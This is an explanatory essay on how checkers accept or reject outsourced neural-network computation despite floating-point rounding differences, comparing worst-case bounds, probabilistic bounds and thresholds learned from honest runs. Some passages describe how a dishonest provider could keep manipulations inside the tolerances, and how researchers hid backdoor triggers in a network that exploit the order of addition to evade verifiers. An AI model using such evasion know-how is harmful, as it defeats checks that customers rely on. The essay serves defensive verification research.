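# Learned error thresholds and worst-case rounding bounds as tests for accepting neural-network computation

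## What a checker must decide, and why honest runs differ

Verifying outsourced neural-network computation means establishing that the provider, the party that ran the network on its own machines, used the agreed model, settings and inputs. Most users lack hardware that can run the largest models, so they send their requests to a provider and see only the result it reports.

Suppose a customer pays for Llama-3.1-405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider could save money by answering with the 70-billion-parameter version, or with a quantized copy of the large model, which stores each weight in 8 bits and so needs less memory and computing time. The answers would still be fluent, so a customer who suspected the switch would have little evidence of it.

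There is some evidence that such switches happen. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a test that matches a model's answers against the "fingerprints" of known models. The test is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove which model ran or that the seller meant to deceive. Faults can do similar damage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's own service that for weeks kept the model from choosing its most likely next words.

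A customer who has only the returned text can still test statistically for substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores a batch of responses by how improbable each is under the claimed model. In simulated trials of 200 requests, with a substitute answering one in ten, this audit detected the substitution in 33% of trials in the hardest of its four main settings and in every trial in the easiest. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of trials. But a batch result cannot show whether a particular answer came from the right computation.

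Someone with access to the model's weights can check more directly, by running the same model on the same input and comparing this reference run with the provider's claim. The provider had to generate its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the checker already has the whole answer and can process all of it in parallel, often at three to five times the throughput, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The two parties must first agree on a specification that covers the weights, the numerical precision and the sampling settings. If computers did exact arithmetic, any difference between the claim and the reference run would be a sign of error or fraud.

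### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers do not do exact arithmetic on the numbers that neural networks use. The 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number, together with a sign and an exponent. Near $10^8$, that leaves a gap of 8 between one representable number and the next. $10^8$ is itself representable, but $10^8 + 1$ is not, so the computer rounds it to the nearest number it can store, which is $10^8$ again. Hence, in FP32,

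$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1.$$

Both lines add the same three numbers, and both follow the arithmetic standard, IEEE 754, to the letter. Only the order differs.

The unit roundoff, $u$, is the largest relative error a single rounding can make. In FP32 it is $2^{-24}$, about 6 parts in 100 million. The rounding that lost the 1 was well within this limit, at about one part in 100 million, but the subtraction then removed the large number and left an error as large as the correct answer. In bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format common in language models, $u$ is $2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%, and neighbouring numbers near $10^8$ are more than half a million apart.

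A neural network consists of operators, which are tensor-level steps such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax (which turns a list of scores into probabilities). Each element in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum, often of thousands of products, that can be added in very many orders. The order can change the computed result, even for a short sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, adds four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer produces 102 different answers, all of them tiny.

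### Why GPUs change the order

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, are fast because they do many calculations at once. One common version of the H100, for instance, has 132 active processing cores. To keep them busy, a kernel (the small program that carries out an operator) may split a long sum into parts, add up each part on a different core and then combine the partial sums. Adding a hundred numbers in five groups of twenty involves a different sequence of roundings from adding them left to right.

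Variation in the order in which cores finish explains little of why language models' results differ between runs, though it is the usual explanation. It matters for kernels that use "atomic" additions, in which each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) studied this kind of variation and how replacing atomic additions with deterministic alternatives affects performance. But a language model's forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, normally contains no atomic additions, according to an article by Thinking Machines, which also repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

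A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Kernels divide their sums differently for different batch sizes, so other users' traffic can slightly change the numbers computed for a request. Thinking Machines sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with the model set always to pick the most probable token, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) documents results that depend on the batch in text-to-image models too.

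Fused kernels are another source of difference. To save time, a compiler can merge a multiplication and the addition that follows it into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. This can change the last bits even when the order of operations stays the same. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, had to copy one such merger in a language model's attention kernel before a software imitation of the GPU matched the real one.

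The type of device also affects the result. Nvidia's standard library chooses among many matrix-multiplication kernels by rules that depend on the GPU, and the GPU's specialised matrix units, called tensor cores, do their internal additions differently from one generation to the next. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications with identical inputs on three GPU types, the A100, L40S and H100, using the library's FP32 path. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three. Where two devices disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output elements differed, but the largest difference was only between 0.3 and 5 millionths of the output's scale. Spreading a model over several GPUs adds more variation because partial sums have to cross between devices. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor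 Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists both the division of the work and the operations that recombine it among the causes of this variation.

Differences of a few millionths are usually harmless in a single operator, but they can change which token a model chooses when two have almost equal scores. The two runs then continue different texts. Yuan et al. (2025) measured this effect in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations in bf16, and the length of the answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens. A checker therefore feeds the provider's tokens into the reference run instead of generating its own, so that each position starts from the same text and the numbers remain comparable.

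Researchers disagree about how much of this variation is random. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks*, call it intrinsic to the GPU software in production use. Cankaya found variation between runs with the same settings only in certain kernels that unpack integer-quantized weights. Otherwise, the bits were identical whenever the GPU model, weights, software versions, division of work among GPUs and batch size were the same, even on different physical cards at two hosting companies. The experiments favour Cankaya on whether the variation is random, but a checker can rely on this consistency only if it knows all those settings and can match them. In an open market of providers with mixed hardware, that often will not be possible, and the variation is then effectively random to the checker.

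### Two kinds of error, and two meanings of "sound"

A checker that cannot insist on equality must choose an acceptance region, the set of claimed outputs it will accept for given inputs. Karvonen and colleagues frame this choice as a statistical test of whether the provider followed the specification, in which case every discrepancy is benign numerical noise, or departed from it. The checker decides by testing whether some measure of the discrepancy exceeds a threshold.

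Such a test can reject honest work (a false rejection) or accept dishonest work (a false acceptance). For a given measure of discrepancy, widening the acceptance region makes false rejections rarer but lets a dishonest provider deviate further without being caught. The two errors also harm different people. A false rejection may cost an honest provider money, while a false acceptance leaves the customer with a result that nobody agreed to.

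The word "sound" has nearly opposite meanings in two related fields. In numerical analysis, a rounding bound is sound if it contains every result that an honest execution could produce. In the theory of proofs and protocols, a verification scheme is sound if it rejects dishonest claims and complete if it accepts honest ones. A checker that accepts any result within a sound rounding bound is therefore complete, but not necessarily sound in the protocol sense.

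Softmax outputs are probabilities, so they always lie between 0 and 1. A rule that accepts any probability within 1 of the reference value therefore rests on a sound bound, in the sense that no honest run can violate it, but the rule would also let a provider return any probabilities at all. Yao and colleagues call their worst-case rounding bounds sound in this sense. They also list soundness as a security objective, meaning that the protocol detects deviations beyond the committed bounds. That objective is weaker than it may appear, because a manipulation that stays inside the bounds does not count as a failure.

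### How a dispute runs in TAO

Much of the evidence on how well acceptance regions work comes from the same project. Its protocol, first called NAO, is now called TAO, for tolerance-aware optimistic verification, and appeared at the computer-systems conference EuroSys in 2026. "Optimistic" means that a result stands unless somebody objects in time.

Before any request arrives, the model's owner publishes cryptographic commitments to the weights, the graph of operators and a table of permitted errors for each operator. A commitment is a short digest of the data that would no longer match if the data were changed. The provider (the "proposer" in the paper) then runs the model with ordinary GPU kernels and commits to the input and output. A coordinator keeps the commitments, enforces the deadlines and holds the deposits that the loser of a dispute forfeits. In the prototype, the coordinator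 is a set of programs on an Ethereum test network, but a trusted company could do the same job.

A challenger who re-runs the computation and finds too large a difference can open a dispute. The provider cuts the graph into $N$ consecutive slices and commits to the tensors that enter and leave each one. The challenger re-executes the slices, compares its outputs with the provider's element by element, and picks the first slice whose differences exceed the permitted errors. Both sides repeat this on that slice until a single operator remains. A graph of 4,096 operators would take 12 rounds of halving, or 4 rounds of cutting eight ways. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, Yao and colleagues report 13 steps with halving, during which the challenger did between 0.46 and 1.00 times the arithmetic of one ordinary forward pass.

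Older blockchain dispute games also narrow a disagreement by repeated division, but they look for the first processor instruction at which two records differ. On GPU output, that search would stop at the first harmless rounding difference. TAO permits some error, so its search can pass over differences of ordinary size. For generated text, Yao and colleagues propose searching first for the earliest offending token and then within that token's computation, with a tie-break rule fixed in advance for near-equal choices.

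When one operator is left, the earlier commitments fix its inputs, so the provider cannot blame a discrepancy on an earlier step. The challenger computes a reference output and compares its difference from the provider's output with a worst-case bound derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If any element lies outside the bound, the provider must prove otherwise or lose. If every element lies inside, the challenger can still call a committee. Each member re-runs the operator and compares the errors with thresholds learned from earlier honest runs, and the committee decides by majority. The learned thresholds are stricter than the bound, but unlike the bound, they require trust in the committee.

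Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in FP32, with lower-precision shortcuts switched off. The unit roundoff of bf16 is 65,536 times that of FP32, so their figures do not apply directly to models served in bf16.

TAO uses two criteria that other proposals treat as rivals. Some proposals derive the acceptance region from the worst-case rounding error of the arithmetic, so that no compliant provider can fall outside it. Others derive it from the measured spread of honest runs, since real rounding errors are usually far smaller than the worst case. A third group allows no tolerance, because the provider and checker can arrange to reproduce the same roundings and then compare bits.

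## The case for worst-case rounding bounds

A checker can use the number format's unit roundoff, the number of operations behind each output, and the inputs to calculate how much rounding alone could have changed a result. It doesn't need data from any other run.

Supporters of worst-case bounds point out that learned thresholds depend on the GPUs and inputs used to set them, and may need updating when a provider installs a new device or library. A worst-case bound is computed from the disputed inputs, so it applies equally well to a prompt nobody has tried. Anyone who has the inputs can repeat the calculation without relying on a committee. Yao and colleagues, whose TAO protocol can settle a dispute over a single operator this way, see not having to trust the committee's honesty as a main advantage.

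Worst-case rounding bounds rely on the assumption that the hardware follows IEEE 754 and rounds each result to the nearest representable number. Libraries may add numbers in any order but may not change the arithmetic.

### From one rounding to a whole sum

The derivation starts from a standard model of one operation. If $x \circ y$ is the exact result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, the computer returns

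$$\mathrm{fl}(x \circ y) = (x \circ y)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u.$$

Adding three numbers takes two operations, with errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$:

$$\hat{s} = \big((x_1 + x_2)(1+\delta_1) + x_3\big)(1+\delta_2) = (x_1 + x_2)(1+\delta_1)(1+\delta_2) + x_3(1+\delta_2).$$

Each number therefore reaches the total with one factor of $(1+\delta)$ for every addition it went through. In a sum of $n$ numbers there are at most $n-1$ such factors. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, use a textbook lemma for this situation: a product of $k$ factors differs from 1 by at most

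$$\gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1 - ku},$$

provided that $ku < 1$. Giving every number the largest possible error yields the worst-case bound for a sum:

$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \gamma_{n-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|.$$

Yao and colleagues derive this bound for numbers added from left to right, but the same reasoning applies to any order. Adding $n$ numbers always takes $n-1$ additions, so no number can go through more than $n-1$ of them. A checker can therefore use the bound without knowing which kernel the provider ran.

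Suppose an output is the sum of 4,096 numbers in FP32, with an average magnitude of 1. Their absolute values add up to 4,096 and $\gamma_{4095}$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$, so the permitted error is about 1. If the signs are random, the total would typically be around 64. The permitted error depends on the magnitudes of the numbers, so it stays the same when they nearly cancel.

The condition $ku < 1$ is easy to meet in FP32, but in bf16, where $u = 2^{-8}$, the formula fails at 256 additions. Kernels for bf16 models usually keep the running total in FP32. The FP32 bound then applies to the sum, and the kernel makes one larger rounding when it stores the result.

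### A tighter bound, if errors behave like noise

A worst-case bound assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and pushes the total in the same direction. If errors were equally likely to go either way, most would cancel, and the total error would grow with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives bounds that grow this way for the sums of products in a matrix multiplication, confirming numerical analyst James Wilkinson's old intuition.

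In Yao and colleagues' version, the errors are independent, average zero and never exceed $u$. The factor $\gamma_k$ then gives way to

$$\tilde{\gamma}_k(\lambda) = \exp\!\left(\lambda\sqrt{k}\,u + \frac{ku^2}{1-u}\right) - 1 \approx \lambda\sqrt{k}\,u,$$

which holds with a probability of at least $1 - 2\exp(-\lambda^2(1-u)^2/2)$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the bound wider and more reliable. TAO uses $\lambda = 4$, for a probability of at least 99.93%. In the example of 4,096 numbers, the factor falls to about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, one sixteenth of the worst case, and the permitted error falls from about 1 to about 0.06. *Probabilistic Error Analysis For Sequential Summation of Real Floating Point Numbers* (2021) reports a typical improvement of two orders of magnitude.

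TAO uses probabilistic rounding bounds in practice because deterministic ones would accept much larger deviations from a dishonest provider. I think this is a sensible engineering choice, but it gives up the guarantee that no honest run can exceed the bound, which was part of the original case for worst-case bounds.

The guarantee is also weaker than 99.93% makes it sound. It applies to one output element at a time, and the provider loses if any element falls outside. Consider an operator that produces 4,096 numbers for each of 1,000 tokens, about 4.1 million elements in all. A failure rate of up to 0.067% would allow about 2,700 honest elements to break the bound. (This calculation, like the next one, is not from the TAO paper.)

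Real failures should be far rarer than the guarantee allows. According to *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), bounds of this type are still too pessimistic by a factor of around $\sqrt{n}$, or 64 for 4,096 numbers, when the numbers come from a distribution that averages zero. Raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 7.7 would also strengthen the guarantee, cutting the chance of even one violation among the 4.1 million elements to at most about one in a million. The bound would roughly double, to $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$, but would still be eight times tighter than the worst-case bound.

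But no value of $\lambda$ fixes the assumption about noise. Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so the same operation on the same numbers always makes the same error. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* acknowledges the objection that rounding errors do not seem to behave like random variables. Beuzeville and colleagues replace independence with the weaker condition that each error averages zero regardless of earlier errors. This condition is known to hold for stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* describes the result as only a rule of thumb for the rounding that GPUs normally do. That may be good enough for ordinary data, but someone who can choose the inputs may be able to make the errors accumulate in one direction.

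### Carried error and fresh rounding in a softmax

Most operators do more than add, so TAO has templates for softmax and 35 other common operators. Each template breaks its operator into small steps and computes an error limit alongside the value. The limit at each step has two parts, carried error and fresh rounding. Carried error is the error already in the step's inputs, multiplied by the step's sensitivity to them (its derivative). Fresh rounding is the error the step itself adds. Steps that only move data, such as slicing a tensor, add no rounding error.

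Softmax shows how the parts combine. The operator takes a list of scores $x_i$, subtracts the largest score $m$ from each, exponentiates the differences and divides by their total:

$$z_i = x_i - m, \qquad e_i = \exp(z_i), \qquad S = \sum_j e_j, \qquad y_i = e_i / S.$$

Writing $\varepsilon$ for the error limit of each quantity, the template of Yao and colleagues is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_{z_i} &\le \underbrace{u(|x_i| + |m|)}_{\text{fresh}} \\
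\varepsilon_{e_i} &\le \underbrace{|e_i|\,\varepsilon_{z_i}}_{\text{carried}} + \underbrace{2u|e_i|}_{\text{fresh}} \\
\varepsilon_S &\le \underbrace{(1 + \tilde{\gamma}_{n-1})\sum_j \varepsilon_{e_j}}_{\text{carried}} + \underbrace{\tilde{\gamma}_{n-1}\sum_j |e_j|}_{\text{fresh}} \\
\varepsilon_{y_i} &\le \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{e_i}}{|S|} + \frac{|e_i|\,\varepsilon_S}{|S|^2}}_{\text{carried}} + \underbrace{u|y_i|}_{\text{fresh}}
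\end{aligned}
$$

The subtraction's inputs carry no error because the dispute has already fixed the scores. The exponential turns an absolute error in $z_i$ into a relative error of the same size and adds its own error. IEEE 754 doesn't specify how accurate a GPU's exponential must be, so TAO relies on the maximum errors that Nvidia states for such functions. The total $S$ includes the errors of all the exponentials plus the rounding error of a long sum. The division then carries errors from both its numerator and its denominator.

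The long sum accounts for most of the limit, whether the rounding factor is probabilistic or deterministic. Suppose, as an illustration that is not from the paper, that there are 4,096 scores between −10 and 10. The subtraction can be off by $20u$ and each exponential by a relative $22u$. The total can be off by about $278u$, of which $256u$ comes from rounding during the summation itself. Adding the numerator's $22u$ and the final rounding gives a limit of about $301u$, or $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$, so a probability of 0.5 could be wrong by about 9 millionths. Replacing the probabilistic factor with the deterministic one raises the limit to about $4{,}140u$, or $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$.

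TAO's templates are first-order approximations based on derivatives, and they ignore the small errors made in computing the limits. The neglected terms are tiny in FP32 but would matter more in bf16, where an error of $20u$ in the exponent is about 8%.

The templates propagate rounding error only within a single operator. Across a deep network, the accumulated error would make the bound too loose to be useful, so TAO first narrows a dispute to one operator with agreed inputs.

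### Exact results and deployed results

The bounds above limit the distance between a computed result and the exact one. TAO's test instead compares the provider's result with a reference run in FP32, which has rounding errors of its own. If the provider's result is too high by the full bound $\tau$ and the reference is too low by $\tau$, both are within the bound, but they differ by $2\tau$. TAO allows a difference of only $\tau$, so in principle it could find an honest provider at fault. This follows from the definitions, and Yao and colleagues do not report having seen it.

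Honest errors are usually so far below the bound that the missing factor of two should rarely matter, but a rule meant to accept every compliant run should still account for it. Allowing $2\tau$ would fix the problem but would also double the error allowed to a dishonest provider. A better remedy is to compute the reference in 64-bit arithmetic, whose unit roundoff is about half a billion times smaller. The reference would then be nearly exact, so $\tau$ would be the right limit. For a single operator, the extra computation should be manageable.

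Rounding has also caused errors in programs that try to prove properties of neural networks, such as that no tiny change to an image can alter its label. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes a search that found pairs of nearly identical images that standard PyTorch code classified differently. The verification program had declared this impossible because it did not model rounding correctly.

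*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, ICML 2025) argues that modelling the rounding in the verifier's own calculation is not enough either. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the calculation and rounds both outwards, so the final interval always contains the exact result. But the paper proves that if the deployed system may add numbers in any order, some inputs can produce a legitimate result outside the interval.

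One of their examples adds 512 ones, then $2^{24}$, then $-2^{24}$. From left to right, FP32 makes no rounding error and the answer is 512, so the interval contains only that number. If the hardware starts with $2^{24}$, it loses every one of the ones to rounding and returns 0. Szász and colleagues built sums like this into a network that recognises handwritten digits, as hidden triggers for bad behaviour. With one trigger, running PyTorch on a GPU gave an accuracy of 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of ten. All ten verifier configurations caught that trigger, but all ten missed the one made from 512 ones. (That trigger did not fire in any of the eight environments tested, though other orders of addition would set it off.)

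The worst-case summation bound still covers this example. For the same 514 numbers, it permits an error of about 1,026, enough to accept the answer 0. It applies to every order of addition, whereas the intervals follow only one. The probabilistic bound permits an error of only about 181 at $\lambda = 4$, so a checker whose reference run returned 512 would reject an honest provider that returned 0. The bound fails here because all 512 roundings lose exactly 1 in the same direction, which the noise assumption rules out. Both error limits follow from the formulas above but do not appear in the paper.

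The example also shows a limit of any check based on rounding. Honest computation can produce either 512 or 0, so a checker that must accept honest work has to accept both, even if the model's maker designed the weights to make the model misbehave on one of them.

Szász and colleagues conclude that guarantees about deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the environment, including its precision, rounding rules and order of operations.

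### Rounding contracts

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), proposed in November, is the most developed attempt to write such assumptions down. It is meant for customers of closed models, who cannot re-run the computation because the weights are secret. The provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. For randomly chosen blocks of the computation, the proof recalculates the output almost exactly from the inputs that the provider's engine recorded, then checks that the engine's output is close enough. The nearly exact reference avoids the factor-of-two problem, and errors do not build up from one block to the next because every block starts from recorded inputs.

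A rounding contract defines "close enough". Before serving any requests, the provider commits to a maximum error for every kind of operator and number format, using a fixed menu of formulas. The main entries are these:

| Operation | Largest permitted error |
|---|---|
| Storing a value $v$ | $u\lvert v\rvert + \eta$, with $u$ ranging from $2^{-24}$ in FP32 to $2^{-4}$ in an 8-bit format |
| Sum of products $\sum a_i b_i$ | $\gamma_h \sum \lvert a_i b_i\rvert + \eta$, where $h$ is the effective depth of the additions |
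| Sum of products split into segments | A similar limit that allows for storing the partial sums, taken at the worst permitted split |
| Function $f$ applied to each element | $u_f\lvert f(x)\rvert + \eta_f$ |
| Attention | A combined limit for its scores, exponentials and weighted sums |
| Sum across several GPUs | Depends on how they are connected; $P$ GPUs in a ring give a depth of $P-1$ |

Using the depth $h$ instead of the number of terms makes the bound much smaller, because a kernel that adds many numbers in parallel sends each of them through far fewer than $n-1$ additions. Song's default limit is based on an assumed depth of $n/16 + 64$, or 320 for a sum of 4,096 products. This gives a factor of about $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$, almost as small as TAO's probabilistic one. The factor depends on an assumption about how the kernel is built, but none about randomness.

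The additive term $\eta$ accounts for numbers too small for the format to represent, which TAO's derivation excludes. Song gives an example with 1,025 attention scores. One score is 0, with a value of 0, and the others are −104.5, each with a value of $2^{60}$. In FP32, $e^{-104.5}$ rounds to zero, so a compliant kernel returns 0, while the exact answer is about $2^{-81}$. The difference is negligible, but a purely relative limit would reject the honestly computed result.

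Blocks contain several operations, so the limits have to be combined. Suppose an operator $o$ should have received $x$ but received the slightly wrong input $\hat{x}$. Let $\Lambda$ be the most that this could change the operator's exact output. The contract says that the computed output $\hat{o}(\hat{x})$ is within $u|o(\hat{x})| + \eta$ of the exact output for the input it received. Since $|o(\hat{x})|$ is at most $|o(x)| + \Lambda$, the total error satisfies

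$$|\hat{o}(\hat{x}) - o(x)| \le (1+u)\Lambda + u|o(x)| + \eta.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the carried error and the rest is fresh rounding, much as in TAO's templates. A first-order approximation would drop the extra $u\Lambda$ term. As a check, storing a number twice in the same format gives a relative error of at most $2u + u^2$, which is correct.

Worst-case rounding bounds need extra data. For a matrix multiplication, the proof must include the sum of the absolute values of the products as well as the products themselves. Song therefore has the provider commit to a second matrix, built from the absolute values of the weights, which raises storage from about 32 to 64 bytes per parameter.

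A provider that wrote its own contract would have an incentive to make it loose. In Song's design, hardware or software vendors publish contracts for their products, the provider commits to its choice before serving requests, and a public ceiling limits how loose that choice can be. The provider can still choose more tolerance than its hardware needs, so Song calculates the chance of catching a cheat as though every provider had chosen the maximum the ceiling allows.

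The main theorem is that compliant work is never rejected for numerical reasons, provided that every kernel meets its contract and a one-time calculation from the weights shows that no number can overflow its format. This holds for every request the service accepts, including adversarial prompts, and for any batch, order of addition or number of GPUs. Song proved the part about choosing tokens in the proof-checking language Lean and the rest on paper. The theorem doesn't cover models that use chunked linear attention because their error formula is still an open problem.

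I find this much more convincing than an appeal to IEEE 754 alone, mainly because its assumptions are explicit. The theorem does not show that real kernels satisfy their contracts, and in Song's own tests a common default setting violated one. But testers can check this assumption one operator at a time by feeding each kernel difficult inputs and comparing its output with exact arithmetic. If a kernel fails, honest providers lose valid proofs, but the failure does not make cheating easier.

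The theorem also does not guarantee that the check will catch cheats. A contract with enormous limits would satisfy it, so the ceiling on those limits matters. Song makes no general claim that the limits can distinguish neighbouring number formats when the weights are the same.

### The argument against fixed tolerances

Song argues that cancellation prevents any fixed relative tolerance, such as 1% of the reference, from working for all inputs, though such a rule would be simpler. An honest FP32 run can compute $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ as 0 instead of 1, a relative error of 100%. The worst-case bound for this sum scales with the size of the inputs and permits an absolute error of about 24, so it accepts this result.

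A fixed absolute tolerance can reject honest runs, since multiplying all the inputs by a thousand also multiplies the rounding error by about a thousand. More generally, Song argues that any fixed rule based on the overall sizes of the reference and the error will reject an honest run on some inputs. The same objection seems to apply to learned caps, since they are set before the input arrives.

This argument is about all possible inputs, and Song accepts that a fixed tolerance may work well on natural ones. The disagreement is therefore about how much a very rare failure matters. Song argues that it matters a lot for a service with secrets, because whether an honest computation falls outside the tolerance depends on its internal values, which depend on hidden prompts and reasoning. A customer who sees that the provider could not produce a proof has learned something about those prompts or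 that reasoning. Other customers' requests in the same batch can also change the rounding, so a refusal could leak information between customers.

Rare refusals still leak information. At a rate of one in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million, someone who sends $2^{20}$ requests has roughly a 63% chance of seeing at least one refusal. The provider cannot hide a refusal by announcing an outage, because the outage would reveal the same information. Strict zero knowledge therefore requires that numerical refusals never happen, and only a limit that covers every compliant run can guarantee this.

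It is less clear how much an attacker could learn in practice. The formal definition counts any detectable difference as a failure, even though one refusal in a million requests may reveal very little about a prompt. The argument is also weak in TAO's main setting, where the weights are public and the challenger can re-run the model on the same input. The challenger could have computed almost everything a rejection reveals, so a tolerance that fails once in a million runs may be acceptable if it catches more cheating.

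## The case for thresholds learned from honest runs

A worst-case bound is the largest error that rounding could cause. Supporters of learned thresholds care more about how much honest machines actually differ, which anyone can measure by running the same model on several of them.

Yao and colleagues consider even the probabilistic form of the derived bounds too conservative for real workloads. TAO can also apply those bounds only to single operators, whereas errors can be measured at any point, from the output of one operator to the words a model outputs. Measurements also include effects that anyone deriving a bound must assume or look up, such as the accuracy of a GPU's exponential function.

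The drawback is that a learned threshold describes only the runs it was learned from. Somebody has to decide which machines and inputs represent honest work, which differences to measure and how much margin to add.

### How TAO sets its caps

TAO learns separate limits for every operator in a model. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 sample inputs and on four types of Nvidia GPU, the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. Four types make six pairs, so each operator has 300 comparisons. If $y_j$ and $y_k$ are the values of one output element on GPUs $j$ and $k$, the absolute and relative differences are

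$$e_{\text{abs}} = |y_j - y_k|, \qquad e_{\text{rel}} = \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{|y_j| + \epsilon},$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Longer prompts produce larger tensors, so a limit for each element would not carry over from one input to the next. TAO instead sorts the differences and records 22 percentiles: the 1st, every fifth from the 5th to the 95th, the 99th, and the 100th (the largest difference). These form the error percentile profile of one operator for one input and one pair of GPUs.

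For each percentile $p$, TAO takes the largest value found in any comparison and multiplies it by the safety factor $\alpha$ to obtain the cap:

$$\tau(p) = \alpha \cdot \max_{j,k,s} \mathcal{P}^{(j,k,s)}(p), \qquad \alpha = 3.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}^{(j,k,s)}(p)$ is the profile for GPUs $j$ and $k$ on input $s$. Absolute and relative differences have separate caps, for a total of 44 per operator. TAO takes the maximum separately at each percentile, so the cap on the median may come from one prompt and the cap on the largest error from another prompt on different GPUs. The combined profile can therefore be wider than that of any single honest run, even before the multiplication by three.

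The factor of three is a safety margin for uncertainty in the calibration. None of the attacks that Yao and colleagues tried against the learned caps succeeded at this setting. The model's owner fixes the caps before any dispute, and anyone with the same types of GPU can repeat the measurements.

To test a claim, the checker computes the profile $q(p)$ of the differences between the provider's output and a reference run. It accepts the claim if

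$$\max_{p}\, \max\left\{ \frac{q_{\text{abs}}(p)}{\tau_{\text{abs}}(p)},\; \frac{q_{\text{rel}}(p)}{\tau_{\text{rel}}(p)} \right\} \le 1.$$

The largest ratio of an observed percentile to its cap must not exceed 1, so a claim fails if it exceeds any one of the 44 caps, even if it is well within the other 43.

The calibration runs whole models, so the difference measured at an operator includes error inherited from earlier operators as well as the operator's own rounding. When a dispute reaches its last operator, both sides have agreed on the inputs, so no inherited error remains. The caps are therefore looser at that stage than the safety factor alone would make them. However, Yao and colleagues report that mean differences between devices, typically between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, did not grow systematically with depth in the three models they plotted.

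### What the stability checks measure

Yao and colleagues used four diagnostics to test whether the profiles had stabilized by the fiftieth input. All four track the median of an operator's error at a given percentile as the sample grows. They measure how far this running median drifts over the last ten inputs, how much any one input affects it, how large its latest changes are, and how much the median varies between groups of ten consecutive inputs.

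The results look good. At the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, the first three measures were at most 5%, 2% and 3% for nine operators in ten, and the fourth was at most 11%.

But the diagnostics cannot show whether 50 inputs are enough. They rely on medians, which extreme inputs barely affect, while the caps depend on the most extreme input. Suppose an operator's 90th-percentile error is between 1 and 2 millionths on 49 inputs and 20 millionths on the fiftieth. Removing the fiftieth input would lower the cap from 60 millionths to at most 6, but it would hardly change the median, so the profile would still look stable. The diagnostics also cover only the 10th to 90th percentiles, which leaves out the caps on the largest errors.

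New devices or libraries can also make the caps outdated. Yao and colleagues suggest listing the permitted configurations in advance, calibrating for each, and updating the caps when honest work on a new configuration causes a dispute. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) studies an error check for bf16 matrix multiplication on a single Tesla T4 GPU. All 44 of its test cases gave identical bits on repeated launches, but the paper warns against assuming the same of any other hardware.

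### What each cap constrains

An invented example shows why TAO needs caps at several percentiles. Suppose an operator has 1,000 output elements and absolute caps of 3 millionths at the 50th percentile, 12 millionths at the 99th and 30 millionths at the 100th.

| Claimed output | Median error | 99th-percentile error | Largest error | Largest ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 1 | 4 | 12 | 0.40 | Accepted |
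| Same run, largest error raised to 60 | 1 | 4 | 60 | 2.00 | Fails the cap on the maximum |
| Every element wrong by 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.67 | Fails the cap on the median |
| Honest run, nine largest errors raised to 29 | 1 | 4 | 29 | 0.97 | Accepted |

The checker needs caps on both the median and the maximum to catch both faults, because a single outlier has no effect on the median and a small shift of every element stays well below the cap on the maximum.

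Without the cap at 100, the nine errors in the last row could be of any size. In a list of 150,000 scores for possible next tokens, the largest 1% of errors would affect about 1,500 scores, and changing just one can be enough to change the model's choice. Security therefore requires the cap on the maximum, but that cap also depends more than the others on whether the calibration happened to include a difficult input.

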